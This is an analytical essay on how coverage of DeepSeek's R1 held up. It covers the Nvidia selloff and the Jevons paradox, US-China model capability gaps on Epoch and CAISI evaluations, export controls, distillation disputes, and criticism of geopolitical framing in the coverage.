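Investors watching for cheaper training could have sold in December, when DeepSeek published its cost figure. Some specialists were already paying attention. Businessweek reported that executives at Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had noticed the V3 paper about a month before the public heard of DeepSeek, and SemiAnalysis had been writing about the company for months. But V3 alone gave investors less reason to worry, because it was a cheap general-purpose model and OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. R1, released on 20 January, showed that DeepSeek could quickly build a competitive reasoning model on that cheap base.

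Shares still didn't fall until a week after R1's release, probably because attention surged over the weekend, while the exchanges were closed. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and anyone could now try the product without reading a technical paper. The contrast with American spending was also fresh. OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle had just announced Stargate, a data-centre venture starting with $100 billion, and on the Friday Meta had raised its planned investment for the year to as much as $65 billion. Meta's shares reached a record high that day. The timing fits this explanation well, but it can't show how much each event contributed.

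### Cheaper AI and the demand for chips

The weak step in the investors' argument was assuming that fewer chips per model meant fewer chips overall. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power, an effect now called the Jevons paradox. If the price of an AI answer falls to a tenth, total computing doubles if people ask for twenty times as many answers, but halves if they ask for only five times as many. The outcome depends on how strongly demand responds to price, and nobody could work that out from DeepSeek's technical paper.

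Patel and colleagues thought people were overusing the Jevons argument but that it was closer to the truth than the panic. New demand from DeepSeek's models was already affecting the prices of H100 and H200 chips, which they saw as early evidence. Amodei made a related argument that companies would put any savings on training into larger models, because better AI was worth so much to them. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, found that the next day people on Wall Street were calling the market's reaction overdone.

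Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, first responded publicly in an interview released in February 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff* that Huang thought investors imagined AI as one expensive round of training followed by cheap use. He thought they overlooked post-training, in which developers refine a model and teach it to reason, and the computing a reasoning model uses each time it works through a problem.

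Jensen Huang was defending his own company's sales in an interview for one of its business partners. R1 offers little support for his point about post-training, since that stage took only about a twentieth of the GPU-hours used to train V3. His point about use is stronger, because a reasoning model needs extra computing for each answer, which adds up over millions of users.

Spending since then has supported his view. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had planned at least $320 billion of capital spending for 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google AI Head*. By January 2026 analysts expected the same four companies to spend about $475 billion that year, nearly 50% more, Bloomberg's Carmen Reinicke reported. Her article *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later* reports that Nvidia's shares began to recover the day after the crash and were 58% above their post-crash level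 a year later. They were about 31% above their level before the 17% fall.

Investors who sold because they expected budgets to shrink were therefore wrong, at least in the first year. Their broader question, whether the spending would earn enough to justify itself, was still open. Reinicke found investors worried that companies were building too many data centres, and wary of deals in which AI companies finance one another. They especially doubted that OpenAI could pay for the more than $1 trillion of infrastructure it had committed to.

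## How close to the US frontier did the coverage place Chinese labs, and was it right?

In January 2025 Bloomberg's reporters described DeepSeek as roughly level with the best American AI companies. DeepSeek was close, but OpenAI was still ahead. Chinese labs have stayed behind since then, by four to eight months on most independent estimates.

In the download-chart story, which The Edge Malaysia carried at length, Bloomberg's reporters wrote that DeepSeek's model was "widely seen as competitive" with the latest from OpenAI and Meta, but did not say who saw it that way or give any test scores. *Chinese quant whiz built DeepSeek*, Bloomberg's profile of Liang, went further. It stated as fact that he had shown it was possible to match "and even surpass" the best in the field with local engineers and restricted access to chips. The doubts it reported were about the app's capacity, its censorship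 and the number of chips behind it, not about how good the model was.

The reporters quoted a forecast from Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence, who expected China to "further narrow the development gap" over the next 24 months despite its shortage of chips. In June, in the Businessweek cover story that El Cronista translated, Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint said people now measured the gap in months, not years. Businessweek's reporters themselves wrote that R1 had beaten the leading Western models on several accepted tests, a more careful claim than the one in the profile.

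### R1 against OpenAI's o1

R1's closest rival was o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI previewed in September 2024 and released in full that December. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. R1 scores 139.3, the full o1 scores 142.7, and o1-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in September, scores 136.6. The margins of error for R1 and o1 barely overlap, so o1 was probably the better model.

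"Competitive" was therefore fair. R1 was also well ahead of GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship general-purpose model at the time, whose November 2024 version scores 129.8. "Surpass" was true only of particular tests. OpenAI had announced o3, a stronger reasoning model, a month before R1 came out, but did not release the full version until April.

The gap is harder to express in months, because companies release models at irregular intervals. DeepSeek was four months behind if the count starts from o1-mini, which R1 beat, but only one month behind if it starts from o1, which beat R1. The blogger scaling01 describes this problem in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* and prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines.

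### The 24-month forecast

Lea and Lyu's forecast runs until late January 2027. In the passage Bloomberg quoted, they did not say how they would measure the gap, and its size depends on the measure used.

The gap between US and Chinese models on Epoch's index widened during 2025. In November, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found to be the most capable Chinese model at the time. It scores 145.1 on Epoch's index, five points below OpenAI's GPT-5 from August, whereas R1 had been about three points below o1. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 154.0, twelve days after Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

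Chinese labs did somewhat better in 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June by a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months and eight points, more than twice the difference in score between R1 and o1. This is only an indirect measure of China's position, though CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it came out.

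Bloomberg Intelligence's own figures are much more favourable to its forecast. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the firm put the performance gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The gap was down to about 3% by October, following the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Both articles quote Lea, who was in effect assessing his own prediction.

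Such percentages depend heavily on the tests used. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index put the March gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Bloomberg Intelligence's figure, from two months later, was 9%.

Chinese executives and academics also put their country close behind the US. Chi Zhang of Alibaba's cloud business said in June 2026 that China was "100 days behind" in models but still lagged in computing power (Shen, 2026, *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*). Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that before DeepSeek the gap had been two to three years, and since then two to three months. His estimate of two to three years looks too high, since Epoch found no gap longer than 14 months after the start of 2023.

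The forecast has therefore come true by Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages, but the gap in months is not clearly smaller than it was when R1 came out. Wei Sun's estimate of "months, not years" fits nearly all the evidence, but it would also have been true for most of the two years before DeepSeek became known outside the industry.

### Why the answer depends on the measure

CAISI's results for V4 Pro show how much the choice of test matters. The table compares V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the evaluation.

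| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing reported faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Computer security challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (estimated) |

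Both models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so the stronger one has little room to pull ahead. CAISI corrects for this with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ. CAISI then converts abilities to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than 99% of the time, so the results would barely show the same difference in ability.

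V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released only two months earlier in DeepSeek's own figures, but DeepSeek chose which tests to report. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and included some it keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, but these choices make its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's.

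Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, got even more mixed results. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which is writing the parts of a website or app that users see. A week later, the British and American governments' testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was to break into a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. Another test had 41 tasks that called for working attacks on the software inside Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average.

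This suggests that the American lead is largest in long tasks, where a model must take many correct steps in a row. Those tasks are also closer to real work than exam questions. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, similarly told China Daily that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

Chinese labs do better on price. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The savings are useful but far smaller than the differences people talked about in January 2025.

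Low prices have helped adoption. In the 30 days to early October 2026, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash was third. These figures leave out customers who go directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so the whole market may have a different leader.

### Did the export controls fail?

Bloomberg's reporters leaned towards thinking the controls were not working. In the download-chart story, they wrote that an efficient model from a country under sanctions was "challenging the effectiveness of such measures". In the profile, they left open whether the controls could hold off Chinese competition.

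One argument is that the controls backfired. Engineers who cannot buy more chips have to get more out of the ones they have, and methods like DeepSeek's then reduce the advantage of having more chips. Wei Sun called this "Darwinian pressure", because the companies that survive can do more with less. Nvidia added that further restrictions would push DeepSeek towards Chinese chips and so help Huawei, although Nvidia had sales to protect.

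The weakness of this argument is that DeepSeek had never gone without American chips. It had High-Flyer's A100s and trained V3 on H800s. R1 therefore showed what a skilled team could do with a limited supply of these chips, but gave little evidence of how the team would manage without them.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued two days after the crash that US export controls were slowing Chinese companies down. He wrote that DeepSeek had produced a model close to American ones "7-10 months older" at a good deal less cost, according to Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. He thought R1 had arrived at a "crossover point", when reasoning models were so new that several companies could make a good one without much computing power. He expected this to change quickly as everyone spent more on training them, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported.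 Staying ahead would then depend on chips, in his view.

Amodei runs a DeepSeek competitor, and his prediction has been only partly right. At least three other Chinese companies have since made strong reasoning models, though none has led on Epoch's index or in CAISI's tests.

Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, hardly more than R1, yet it scores almost six points higher, so Chinese engineers were still finding ways to get more from the same amount of computation. GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as many operations as K2 Thinking and scores five points higher. Grok 4, from the American company xAI, took perhaps 120 times as many as K2 Thinking and scores only two points higher. Epoch labels its estimates for both American models speculative. If they are roughly right, more computation helps, but companies differ greatly in how well they use it.

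Congress responded mainly by calling for tighter export controls. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China announced a bipartisan report that accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to the Chinese Communist Party and undermining the export rules (*Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek*, 2025). The committee called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security and pressed Nvidia for records of its chip sales, according to Claims Journal's *DeepSeek Poses ‘Profound’ Security Threat, US House Panel Claims* (2025). It recommended stronger controls and incentives for people who report violations, according to a summary by the law firm Mintz (2025). China's embassy said the claims were unfounded, and Nvidia said DeepSeek's chips complied with the rules. In a later letter, the committee said Nvidia's own documents showed that the chipmaker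 had given DeepSeek extensive technical support. If DeepSeek did obtain banned chips, its success would be evidence that the controls were poorly enforced, not that they could not work.

For years Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences to supply them with large amounts of this computing power. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing this access entirely could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The sources are anonymous and the delay is a forecast, but their account is some of the most direct evidence that chips still limit Chinese labs. Labs that are short of chips can still use them efficiently.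 In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said its new design matched the performance of models about three to four times the size.

### Training on American models' answers

American officials have another explanation for China's progress, saying that Chinese developers trained their models on the output of American ones. The House committee alleged in 2025 that DeepSeek had done this unlawfully. DeepSeek's researchers denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples to train R1.

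By 2026 the dispute was about the whole Chinese industry. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

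American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in July 2026 and publicly accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in September. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique, which is true, and said it was open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models.

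An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also mattered. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5, a much larger model it had planned to release in November, gives the official some support. A person familiar with the matter said the delay was partly due to American labs' improved safeguards against distillation. But this evidence concerns one company in 2026 and can't show how much DeepSeek's models relied on OpenAI's in 2024.

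### The complaint about geopolitics

In March 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review argued that much of the coverage of DeepSeek had presented the story "through a geopolitical lens". Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the magazine that mainstream coverage commonly stereotyped every Chinese business, and even every individual, as acting to compete with America. She had read posts on X by DeepSeek's researchers, who seemed to her to regard R1 mostly as a scientific advance. They were proud of it and keen to discuss technical problems with American colleagues.

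Zhou also explained that reporters rarely hear this side because foreign outlets struggle to get journalist visas for China and Chinese founders avoid the English-language press. The founders expect it to turn whatever they say into a story about US-China rivalry.

CJR did not single out Bloomberg, but the criticism fits some of its stories. The download-chart story opens with doubts about "America's lead in AI", and the collection of Weibo posts is entirely about national pride. Bloomberg's market reporters focused more on company profits than on either government. The profile is the best counterexample. It quotes Thomas Qitong Cao of Tufts University on Liang's focus on research and lack of commercial aims, and treats the release of R1's weights as a sign that DeepSeek wanted to work with others, though it also introduces the company as a challenge to a "seemingly-unassailable" American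 lead.

Businessweek's reporters did more to correct that impression in June. They interviewed former employees about their work, described the many Chinese startups that DeepSeek competes with, and wrote that the company's silence had let American critics fill the gap with slurs. But they still presented Liang as a threat to American dominance.

Treating the story as a race between two countries also encouraged reporters to look for a winner, which may be why the profile's writers claimed more for R1 than its results supported. Zhou was more accurate on this point. She said DeepSeek had built on earlier Silicon Valley research that used a lot of chips, and that its success did not mean Chinese companies were overtaking American ones.
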